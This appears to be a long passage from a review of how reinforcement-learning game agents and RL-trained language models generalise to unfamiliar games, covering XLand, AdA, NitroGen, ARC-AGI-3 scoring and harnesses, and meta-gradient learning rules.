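| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 76 | 1,425 | 4,105 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 43.4 | 1.8 | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 193 | 754 | 1,034 |

In three of the nine versions, the trained policy did worse than pressing a single button. In Hero, the agent could get to level 3 or 4 of the ordinary game, but it scored hardly anything when it started at level 5, which adds very little that is new. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that it had memorised routes through the early levels. They could watch this happen in the versions of Freeway with heavier traffic, where scores rose for a while and then fell as training on the ordinary game went on.

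The precautions were two standard techniques from image recognition. One randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, and the other penalises large weights. Both discourage a network from relying on small details. On their own, they raised the score with varying speeds from 15.8 to 20.6 but lowered the score with invisible bricks from 43.4 to 31.0.

They helped much more once the agent could practise. After 50 million frames of practice on the changed version, the old network beat a new network given the same practice in eight of nine cases. It still won in six of nine when the new network got 100 million frames, equal to the old network's total. So the old network contained useful knowledge about the changed games, but it couldn't use that knowledge without retraining, and a test that allowed no practice would have missed it.

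### XLand: generating the tasks

Procgen generated levels automatically, but people wrote each of its 16 games. DeepMind's 2021 XLand project generated the games as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues) describes a simulated 3D playground where up to three players move around, carry objects and use one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three.

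A program builds a world by arranging ramps, walls and platforms on a grid and scattering objects over them. The objects come in three colours and four shapes. Each player gets a goal, which the program assembles from simple conditions such as "near a purple sphere", "holding a yellow cube" or "seeing the opponent". The program can negate conditions and join them with "and" or "or". In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the opponent's goal is to avoid being seen.

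A goal of this form converts directly into a reward. Each condition c is 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't. For the goal "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow one, or see the opponent", the reward at each moment is

r = max( min(c₁, c₂), c₃ )

The min is 1 only if both of the first two conditions hold, and the max is 1 if either option is met. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, and the agent tries to satisfy its goal for as many steps as possible. It receives a first-person view and a description of its own goal, but not the reward, so in a new game it has to recognise from the view whether it has succeeded.

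#### Choosing tasks and building generations

Stooke and colleagues found that RL on a fixed mix of tasks did not produce a broadly capable agent. Most randomly generated tasks teach an agent little at any given moment, because it either solves them already or never earns a reward. Their system tests candidate tasks throughout training and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The settings that define "too easy" and "too hard" also change during training. Several agents train in parallel, and the more successful agents' settings replace the others'.

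Agents are hard to compare across tasks when some tasks allow 900 points and others only 50. The researchers divide each score by the best score any agent has achieved on that task, then rank an agent's results from worst to best and look at several points in the ranking. If an agent improves at the games it already plays well but still scores zero on a fifth of the tasks, the lower end of its ranking doesn't improve. The median and the interquartile mean could hide such failures.

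Training ran for five generations. Each new agent began by imitating the best agent from the previous generation, then continued learning from reward, with earlier agents as its partners and opponents. The imitated behaviour had itself been learned from reward, so training never used human recordings. By the end, each agent in the final generation had trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, made from 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

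The games are less varied than one might expect from that number. With 12 kinds of object, there are 12 goals of the form "be near this object", 66 ways to require two of those goals at once, and 2,145 ways to offer a choice between two such pairs. The games all combine items from a short list of elements, and they share the same physics, controls and gadgets.

#### Results on held-out games

The final agents earned some reward on every held-out test task that a person could solve, but this is a low standard because meeting the goal for one step out of 900 is enough. They also did well at capture the flag, which did not closely resemble any of their training games.

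The agents often used general methods that were not very efficient. Given an unfamiliar goal, an agent might move objects around until the right arrangement came up and then stop. It would look for another player even when its goal did not involve that player, and it removed opponents carrying an object it needed. These habits help in many games but are not the best strategy in any particular one.

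The agents earned no reward on some of the tasks the researchers built by hand. In one, they had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach the goal. The chasm had no way out, and no training world had contained a place like that. The agents walked in and got stuck. They could sometimes build one ramp, but failed when a task needed several. They also failed at a task in which the other player followed them everywhere and they only had to lead it to the right floor.

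Extra practice also helped a lot on new tasks. After 100 million steps on a new task, agents did much better than at first, while networks that started from scratch often learned nothing in the same number of steps. The practice took about half an hour on DeepMind's computers, but would take roughly 150 days at normal playing speed.

### AdA: learning from a few attempts

DeepMind's next agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), appeared in 2023 and adapts to a new task in minutes of play. It learned through reward in an extended version of XLand where objects can transform each other. For example, a black cube touching a yellow sphere might turn both into a purple pyramid. The agent is not always told these rules.

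AdA gets several attempts at each task. The world resets after each attempt, but the network keeps its memory of what happened. Suppose the goal is to hold a purple pyramid and there isn't one in the room. On the first attempt, AdA can push objects together until a cube and a sphere combine into a purple pyramid. On the second, it can go straight to the cube and the sphere without any change to its weights, because the network's input includes its memory of the first attempt.

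AdA learned to do this through ordinary RL, which updated its weights over a vast number of tasks. Training counted the rewards from all the attempts at a task, so a policy that explored on the first attempt could get more total reward than one that repeated its first guess. Farebrother and colleagues had found no benefit from standard meta-learning algorithms on their Atari modes, but those games have fewer than ten variants each on average, while XLand has an almost unlimited number of tasks.

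AdA's scores on held-out tasks rose from one attempt to the next. It improved about as fast as human players on a set of hand-designed tasks. DeepMind found that adaptation improved with larger networks, longer memories and a richer collection of training tasks.

#### How fixed weights can learn

It may seem odd that a network can learn without changing its weights. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, work out one way this can happen in a transformer, the type of network AdA uses for its memory. The input is a record of situations s₁, s₂ and so on, with the rewards that followed. Each layer of the network improves an estimate v of how valuable every situation is:

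new v(s) = v(s) + α × [b₁·κ(s₁, s) + b₂·κ(s₂, s) + …]

Here α is a step size and κ (kappa) measures how similar two situations are. Each b is the error in one recorded step, meaning the reward plus γ times the value of the next situation, minus the current estimate.

If all values on the five-by-five board start at zero and the record contains one move from square A that earned 10 points, the error is 10. When α is 0.1, and A has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to its neighbour, the first layer raises A's value to 1 and the neighbour's to 0.5. The second layer starts from those values and corrects them again. A network with 20 layers can make 20 such corrections in one pass. The same weights would produce different values from a different record.

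This construction also suggests when learning of this kind carries over to a new domain. The same weights work in two domains if situations that count as similar have similar values in both. They fail otherwise, for instance when a wall separates two neighbouring positions and only one has a path to the goal. He and colleagues ran their network on several robot-arm tasks with one set of weights, and its errors shrank as the theory predicts. Their result covers only estimating values, but AdA also has to explore and choose actions. He and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which a transformer trained only on a simulated four-legged robot could adapt to a simulated arm, a running robot and a balancing pole.

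### New games with familiar controls

XLand and AdA are limited to one simulator. Commercial games differ far more from one another, but most provide no reward that a training program can read, and they can't run thousands of times faster than normal. The agents that play the widest range of games have therefore learned mainly by imitation.

#### NitroGen

Videos of people playing games are easy to find, but they rarely show which buttons the player pressed. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of videos in which players display a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. They trained a separate network to read the gamepad, and it identified 96% of button states correctly. They discarded stretches in which the player did nothing for more than half the time, which left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.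 They also masked the gamepad in the training images so that the agent couldn't learn to read the pressed buttons off the screen.

NitroGen takes a single frame and outputs the next 16 controller states. Adding earlier frames made no difference, so it has nothing like AdA's memory. It can't follow instructions or plan far ahead, and the game pauses while it computes.

To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left one game out of training, then trained the network further on recordings of that game. They compared it with a network that had only those recordings to learn from. They did this for two games. In a 3D action role-playing game, with 30 hours of recordings, the benefit of the earlier training depended on the kind of task:

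| Task in the new game | Relative improvement |
|---|---|
| Combat | 52% |
| Finding the way | 25% |
| Mechanics particular to that game | 5% |

The study's best result was a relative improvement of 52%, which would take a success rate of 40% to about 61%. The network had 30 hours of that game to learn from, so the result doesn't show how well an agent plays an unknown game straight away. The improvement averaged 25% in the role-playing game and 10% in the other game, a dungeon game with a tilted overhead view. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the training hours, while games that look and play like the dungeon game are less common.

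The data is also very uneven across the thousand games. Fifteen of them have more than 1,000 hours each, and together they make up over a third of the data.

#### Game-TARS

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that uses basic keyboard and mouse actions, such as pressing a key or moving the mouse a certain distance, so that the same agent can operate any game or program on a computer. Much of its training material was more than 20,000 hours of play. In part of it, the players said their thoughts aloud, and the agent learned to produce such thoughts at important moments.

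In recordings this detailed, more than 90% of players' actions repeat the previous one, so a network trained to copy them could get most of its predictions right by always repeating the last action. Game-TARS therefore halves the weight of an action each time it repeats. If a player holds the forward key for five steps and then jumps, the forward steps count 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16, and the jump counts 1. Together, the forward steps count about twice as much as the jump instead of five times as much.

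With little training data, these basic actions worked no better than higher-level ones such as double-clicking on a particular spot. They became worthwhile with a lot of data, because recordings from every game have the same format. *Game-TARS* reports about twice the success rate of the previous best agent in Minecraft. In 3D browser games it had not trained on, the agent's performance was close to that of people playing them for the first time.

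#### How new is a new game?

An agent may have learned a good deal about a "new" game before being tested on it. DeepMind trained its SIMA agent by imitation to follow instructions in 3D games, and tested it on games left out of that training. But Luo and colleagues note that part of SIMA's vision network had already been trained on images from some of those games. It had not been trained on images from Goat Simulator 3, so the result for that game is the least affected by earlier exposure.

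Some games that are new to an agent also closely resemble ones it was trained on. *GameWAM* (2026) took a model trained on Minecraft and ran it without further training in VoxeLibre, a free game also about digging and building with blocks. The model succeeded in 71 of 120 episodes. The researchers wrote a program to translate the controls and left out tasks that involve menus, which differ a lot between the two games. They present the test as a diagnostic check and do not claim broad transfer.

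### What carries over

NitroGen's results suggest that common skills transfer between games but game-specific ones do not. *Scaling in Games*, a 2026 study that Luo and colleagues summarise, examined this more systematically. The study trained agents further on recorded play, using 120 configurations that varied the amount of data, the number of game worlds and the network size.

More data made agents better in the worlds they had trained on. Training on more varied worlds also made them better in related worlds, but helped only a little in very different ones. Early in training, agents improved almost everywhere, apparently because they were learning the interface, such as that moving the mouse turns the view or that pressing a certain key moves them forward. Later they learned about particular worlds, which helped only in the training worlds and similar ones.

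So an early jump in performance on unseen games can be a misleading sign of later progress. An agent that has just learned to steer will do better in almost any 3D game, but according to this study, its scores on unseen games mostly don't keep rising with more training.

In a smaller experiment on individual skills, *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) trained seven policies, one on each combination of three kinds of game (shooting, obstacle courses and dodging), and tested them on one new game of each kind. Policies that had not trained on shooting scored zero in the new shooting game. In the other two games, policies that had not trained on the matching skill did about as well as random play. The experiment used only 12 to 21 hours of data for each skill and ten episodes per test, so it doesn't show the effect of a much larger training collection.

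Adding obstacle courses to training made policies worse at the new dodging game. They had learned to keep running forwards and fell off sooner. Adding shooting took the same share of training away from dodging but didn't cause this harm, so the harm probably came from the habit of running rather than from less practice at dodging.

Training by reward can improve an agent's performance on new tasks beyond what it achieves through imitation. An agent called Gamer first learned from recorded play, including many hours of Honkai: Star Rail, and then trained by reward. On two side quests left out of training, its success rate rose from 34% after the imitation stage to 80% by the end of training on one, and from 48% to 84% on the other. Both quests were in a game the agent already knew, where transfer is probably easiest.

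*Player-1* (2026) tests an agent on tasks further from its training. The agent first imitated about 6,000 recordings, then trained by reward in 16 artificial environments, which its developers designed around controls that many games share. It succeeded at 38% of a set of 300 Minecraft tasks, compared with 13% for the best other agent. The comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the artificial environments.

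### Is enough variety enough?

Results like these have encouraged the idea that a sufficiently varied training set would produce an agent for any task, and there is a good case for some version of it. In Procgen, the gap between agents' performance on training levels and on new levels shrank as they trained on more levels. XLand's agents could play games they had not been trained on, and AdA adapted better when its training tasks were richer. An agent like AdA doesn't need to have learned the right policy for a new task in advance, as long as its method for finding one still works there.

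Taken literally, though, the claim can't be true of agents that get no practice. Earlier training can't show an agent whether it is on the version of the five-by-five board where A gives 10 points or the one where A takes 10 away. It has to get that information from a description of the task, as XLand's agents do, or by stepping on A.

An agent that can learn from its attempts could lose 10 points once and avoid A from then on. This works only if it can recover from the mistake, and XLand's agents could not recover after they walked into the chasm. All of the millions of tasks they had trained on had a way out, so they had not learned to be careful. People wrote the program that generates the tasks, and that program determines what an agent can learn to expect.

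In less extreme cases, the evidence so far suggests that transfer weakens fairly steeply as tasks become less familiar. NitroGen's advantage fell from 52% in combat to 5% for mechanics found only in the new game. *Game-RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions about 4, 10 or 20 games, with about the same total number of examples in each case. Training on 20 games worked best, but it improved the model by only 1.8% on unfamiliar kinds of games. In *GameSmith* (2026), language models learned from hundreds of artificial games, and transfer grew with the number of game families. The gains from reinforcement learning were concentrated in logical puzzles, the tasks most similar to the games.

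*Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) gives two reasons why RL has worked better in language models than in agents that learn to act from images. Language models have broad knowledge from pretraining on text before RL begins, and all their tasks share one format, text. These agents often lack both advantages, and they tend to overfit to their training environments.

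Without new experience, earlier training helps least on games with unfamiliar rules. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) trained world models, which predict the next screen but don't choose actions, on up to 20 abstract puzzle games and tested them on five others. Before seeing any play from the new games, none of the models predicted more than 3% of the next screens exactly right.

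The researchers then trained each model further on 1,000 recorded moves by people playing the new games. After that, the models trained on more games made fewer mistakes. On one measure, each increase in the number of games helped, up to all 20. On another, the share of changed squares that the model got wrong fell from 35.2% to 31.5% by the eighth game and then levelled off. Adding more recordings of the same games helped little beyond two per game. The researchers did only one training run and had tuned their method on the same five games, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Some language models now do very well in games of this kind, including ARC-AGI-3, which gives its players no instructions.

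## Language models trained with reinforcement learning in unfamiliar games

The language models that now do well in ARC-AGI-3 first learned, in pretraining, to predict the next word across an enormous amount of human writing. They were then trained with RL on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Reinforcing the attempts that worked

A language model writing text fits the same reinforcement learning loop as the five-by-five board. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the network, which assigns a probability to every possible token. The reward usually comes only at the end, and might be 1 if the answer to a mathematics problem is right or a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

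In a common version of the procedure, the model makes several attempts at one problem and a program checks them. Each attempt then gets a number A that compares its reward r with those of the whole group:

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to A. Nobody grades the individual steps, so training also reinforces bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Over many problems, though, useful habits such as checking a result appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, so the model learns them.

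If all eight attempts fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing, much like DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining makes this rarer, because a network that can already imitate mathematical writing gets some problems right before RL begins. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied RL to a pretrained model without giving it any worked solutions to imitate. The model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

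### From mathematics and code to other tasks

Mathematics and code suit this kind of training because answers are easy to check. Answers in most other work are not, so how useful the training is there depends largely on whether the gains from mathematics and code carry over.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had gained little in other areas. But when the researchers trained one model on mathematics alone, RL also improved its results on other kinds of task, while training it to imitate worked solutions often weakened some of its general abilities.

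In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used 92,000 problems from six areas and found that transfer also depends on the subject being tested. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the RL problems came from other areas. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved much only when the model was trained on them directly. The first three areas are common in pretraining text and the others are not, which suggests that RL transfers best to subjects covered in pretraining. The 2026 *GameSmith* result is consistent with this, because the gains from RL on artificial games were mostly in logical puzzles that resembled the games.

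### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests transfer to games designed to resemble nothing the player has seen. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes 135 games made by human designers. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys and an undo button, and click on any cell. The player knows which of these actions are available but not what they do, and has to work out what counts as winning. Nothing on the grid moves until the player acts.

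Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so a player can rely only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide. The designers considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. They also required that a million random actions never beat any level after the first.

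This is a considerably harder test than XLand's, because XLand's test games shared their physics, controls and objects with its training games. Twenty-five of the games are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and use mostly different mechanics. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

#### One level's score

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each completed level, the technical report gives this formula:

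S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the human baseline, the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level on their first try. If h is 20 and the model takes 25 actions, it scores (20/25)² = 0.64, or 64%. If it takes 40, it scores 25%. The foundation stops a run at five times the human baseline, so a completed level earns at least about 4%. Reasoning and the use of software tools don't count as actions.

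Later levels weigh more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5. If the model matches the baseline on the first three, scores 64% on the fourth and fails the fifth, its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64 + 0) / 15 = 57%

A model that completes only the first level, at human speed, gets 1/15, or 6.7%.

#### What 100% means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%, which means that at least two people in a group of about ten completed each game. An average person would score lower. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which people completed in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). In one game all ten players succeeded, and in another only 2 of 14 did.

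The blogger momom2 complains that the metric guarantees high human scores, penalizes any performance below human level, and hides any above it. The first point is fair, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. Squaring does penalize small shortfalls heavily, but the foundation chose it to separate efficient learning from trying everything. In April 2026 the foundation made the scoring more lenient by changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median one and letting a fast level make up for a slow one. This raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

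### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A player could get that score by completing the first level of about four of the 55 games and nothing else.

That spring, the foundation reviewed 160 records of play by the next two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often identified what a button did without forming a rule they could use to plan. They also misidentified new games as ones from their training, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions on controls that didn't exist. Sometimes they completed a level by luck. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required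 pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed almost everything. The foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
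| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The newest figures for the standard harness come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's public score table, *Results*, shows only the higher figure for the last four models and doesn't name the harness, so scores appear to rise more steeply there than they do on the standard harness.

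ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote itself short notes in a kind of algebra that it made up for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a third harness that let it run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened on the screen. This is a world model in the same sense as DreamerV3's, except that Astra wrote it during play, while DreamerV3 learned its own over millions of steps.

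Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. DQN, by contrast, had far more practice on each game than its human tester. Some of Astra's advantage comes from the rules of the test. A model can reason for any length of time between actions without lowering its score. The human players typically spent about seven minutes on a game, without a notepad, and earned a bonus for finishing it rather than for saving moves. Still, even with more time, a person would have had to work out the rules from very little experience, which is what earlier deep RL agents were worst at.

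The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

### What the harness contributes

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal setup. After each action, it discards the model's hidden reasoning and keeps only the notes the model wrote in its reply. The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses features of the company's own service. It keeps the hidden reasoning between actions and condenses old material when the conversation gets too long.

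GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet scored 7.8% on the private ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to missing memory. With the two settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first. Its overall score was 38.3%, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares with Opus 5's 30.2%. But "tripled" fits a rise from Sol's earlier 13.3% on the public games, not from its 7.8% on the private ones. The 38.3% is therefore probably a score on the public games, which are easier, and doesn't show that Sol was ahead of Opus 5.

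Astra used the same weights in both runs, and the adapter contained no information about the games, so the 37-point gap shows how much its score drops when it has to rebuild its understanding from notes after every move. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best result in the standard harness.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its headline. Keeping a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is good, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below 99.9% with similar settings. TNW is right that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

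Some harnesses give a model much more than memory. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one version of a game outside those three, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and plan with it. When a model scored below 80 on a game, they reran the game with another model or setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its harness took Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but the 30% is for the private games and the 100% is for the public ones.

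François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses built with knowledge of the benchmark's games. This distinction seems reasonable for judging how general a model is, because people who tell a model to write down the rules and test them have done part of the work of learning an unfamiliar game. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants an agent that works.

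### Games that don't wait

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, most video games keep running while a model reasons. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which takes about 19 seconds per response, with a faster model, Jev. When the researchers paused the games during each response, Sol did better than Jev in five of six types of game. When the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.5 out of 100 and Jev 13.5. Better instructions raised Jev's average to 24.2 without any change to its weights, but neither model played well.

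Slowness is only part of the problem. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model in the same family as Astra, solved only 29.8% of real-time tasks even when they were paused. It also did poorly on tasks where the scene changed over time but quick reactions weren't needed.

A model can learn to manage its time to some extent. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) trained a small language model to decide when to keep reasoning and when to act, and its play held up better under increasing time pressure than that of models using other methods. The study measured time in tokens rather than seconds and used only simple two-dimensional games. Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 game and web tasks that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 479*, has both a similar token clock and an ordinary clock. Using both helps researchers tell whether a model reasons for too long or just runs on slow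 hardware.

Interfaces can remove other difficulties. Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, reports that Astra cleared the game's starting area for orcs in 40 minutes without dying. It read the data that the game's server sends to a player's computer, along with files of quest information, and never looked at the screen. Agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon have completed Minecraft through a programming interface. Such an interface can report exactly which blocks are nearby and turn a long series of key presses into one command. Luo and colleagues treat an agent that plans through such commands as having different support from one that uses a mouse and keyboard. The Minecraft result is good evidence of long-term planning but poor evidence that the agents could play from the screen.

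Language models still perform unevenly in long games. In a 141-hour Minecraft test covered by Tom's Hardware in *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other system, but it spent hours growing potatoes after an exploding monster killed it. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Chen (2026) found that the best models win this turn-based card game more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and at most 20% at the hardest.

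### How much of this is due to reinforcement learning

Astra combines shared weights with transfer, as those terms were defined for earlier agents, because one network plays dozens of games it has apparently never seen. It is harder to say whether this counts as breadth achieved by RL, since RL started from a network already trained on a large part of what people have written.

Pretraining alone doesn't seem to be enough. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says that language models that answered without reasoning first did badly for years on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of grid puzzles that each have to be solved from a few examples. They still did badly in March 2026, even though they had grown. The first models to do well were OpenAI's o1 and o3, which had learned through RL to reason at length before answering. The foundation likewise attributed Opus 5's jump in July to better logical reasoning, according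 to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

RL without pretraining has achieved much less in these games. The winning entry in a 2025 trial competition was a small image network that used RL to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, far above what language models scored at the launch, although the games were different. But it succeeded mainly by trying many actions, which the scoring penalises.

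Researchers dispute whether RL teaches a pretrained model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on the same problems. The RL-trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given a large number of attempts. This evidence suggests that RL made the models more reliable at finding answers they could already find, and even narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

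*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result after much longer training on a wider mix of problems. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given. Both results can be right, because a short run of RL mostly changes how often the model uses methods it already has, while a long run has time to build on methods that were very rare at first. Both studies used small models by today's standards. Leading models have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and it is hard to believe that the networks they started from would have produced those proofs given enough tries.

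In the spring, the foundation held that reasoning models can automate any field where the pretrained model knows enough and a program can check the answers exactly. It concluded that these models' reasoning depends on what they know in a way that human reasoning doesn't. Astra's results don't fit this view well, because the games need almost no knowledge and Astra learned them faster than people did.

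These results would be less awkward if OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this happened with its first two tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning without being told it. A company can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder by keeping its private games unlike the public ones, but can't rule out such training, because the format of the grid and the actions is public.

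In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive and says the key open question is how robust it is. Marcus expects such models to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended work. Hong (2026) provides some support for this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that score highest on its general index of ability.

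To separate the effects of pretraining and RL, researchers would have to give the same pretrained network different amounts of RL and test each version on new games with the same harness. Nobody has published such a test for a model of Astra's strength. One hint comes from *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), which describes an entry that scored 75.6% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard with an open model. The entry switched to RL-trained weights only partway through one submission, and Frieder credits many choices in the system's design, its training and the way the model runs during play, rather than any one of them. Most likely, pretraining supplied the concepts, the coding ability and some initial chance of success, and RL turned these into a habit of testing ideas and acting on the results. If so, the breadth comes from the combination and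 isn't evidence that RL from scratch could achieve it.

### Learning after training ends

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on RL, and Khurram Javed have a different objection to these systems. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that AI models stop learning too early. Companies fix a model's weights before releasing it, and nothing that happens in use changes them. Sutton thinks that "all learning is continual", and that a system that learns only before release lacks a central part of intelligence.

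Their main reason is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore have only a rough approximation of the world, and must keep correcting that approximation for the part of the world it is in. More training beforehand, or more artificial data, would not remove this need. The usual worry about continual training is that new lessons overwrite old ones. Sutton thinks the ideas behind continual backpropagation can solve this problem. That method keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units so that the network can still learn. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

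Agents can learn even when their weights are fixed. AdA got better from one attempt to the next with its weights unchanged, and Astra worked out the rules of dozens of games in the same way. Frieder's agents test guesses about a game with short runs of actions, then write the confirmed rules, the rejected ones and any useful programs into files. The files remain when the model's context (the text it can take in at once) fills up, so the agent can keep what it has learned.

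This rebuts the claim that such models can't learn from experience at all, but it only partly addresses the big world hypothesis. The games are small and completely predictable, and most take a person only a few minutes, so everything worth knowing about one fits into a page of notes. The knowledge needed for a job that takes years to learn may not fit, and notes are a poor substitute for skill gained through practice. Astra's drop from 99.9% to 62.7% when the harness discarded part of what it had learned also shows that this learning is fragile. Notes on one game don't help with the next unless someone arranges for the model to read them again. ARC-AGI-3 scores every game separately, so it can't show whether an agent that has finished fifty games learns the next one any faster.

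## Machine-learned rules for reinforcement learning

Researchers chose the rule by which DQN learns, which moves its estimates towards a target from the Bellman equation. People also wrote the rules that trained the weights of AdA and GPT-6 Astra, although both can work out a new task without changing those weights. In meta-learning, a machine searches for the learning rule itself, which changes the process φ from the first section.

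### Two nested loops

In the inner loop, an agent learns. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, write one update of its weights θ as

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η)

Here τ (tau) is recent experience, f is the learning rule, and η (eta) stands for the rule's own adjustable numbers. The outer loop measures the reward J that the updated agent earns on fresh experience, and changes η to raise it:

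η′ = η + β · (dJ/dθ′) · (dθ′/dη)

The factor dJ/dθ′ is the effect of the agent's weights on its reward, and dθ′/dη is the effect of the rule on those weights. Their product is the meta-gradient, and β is a step size.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one earns 1 point at once, and the right one earns 3 points a step later. The agent has a single weight θ, the probability that it presses right, and η is the discount rate that the rule applies to the later reward. The rule is

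θ′ = θ + 0.1 × (3η − 1)

With θ = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the bracket is −0.4 and θ falls to 0.46. The agent's average reward is 3θ + (1 − θ), or 1 + 2θ. Because the rule is too short-sighted, training lowers this reward from 2 to 1.92.

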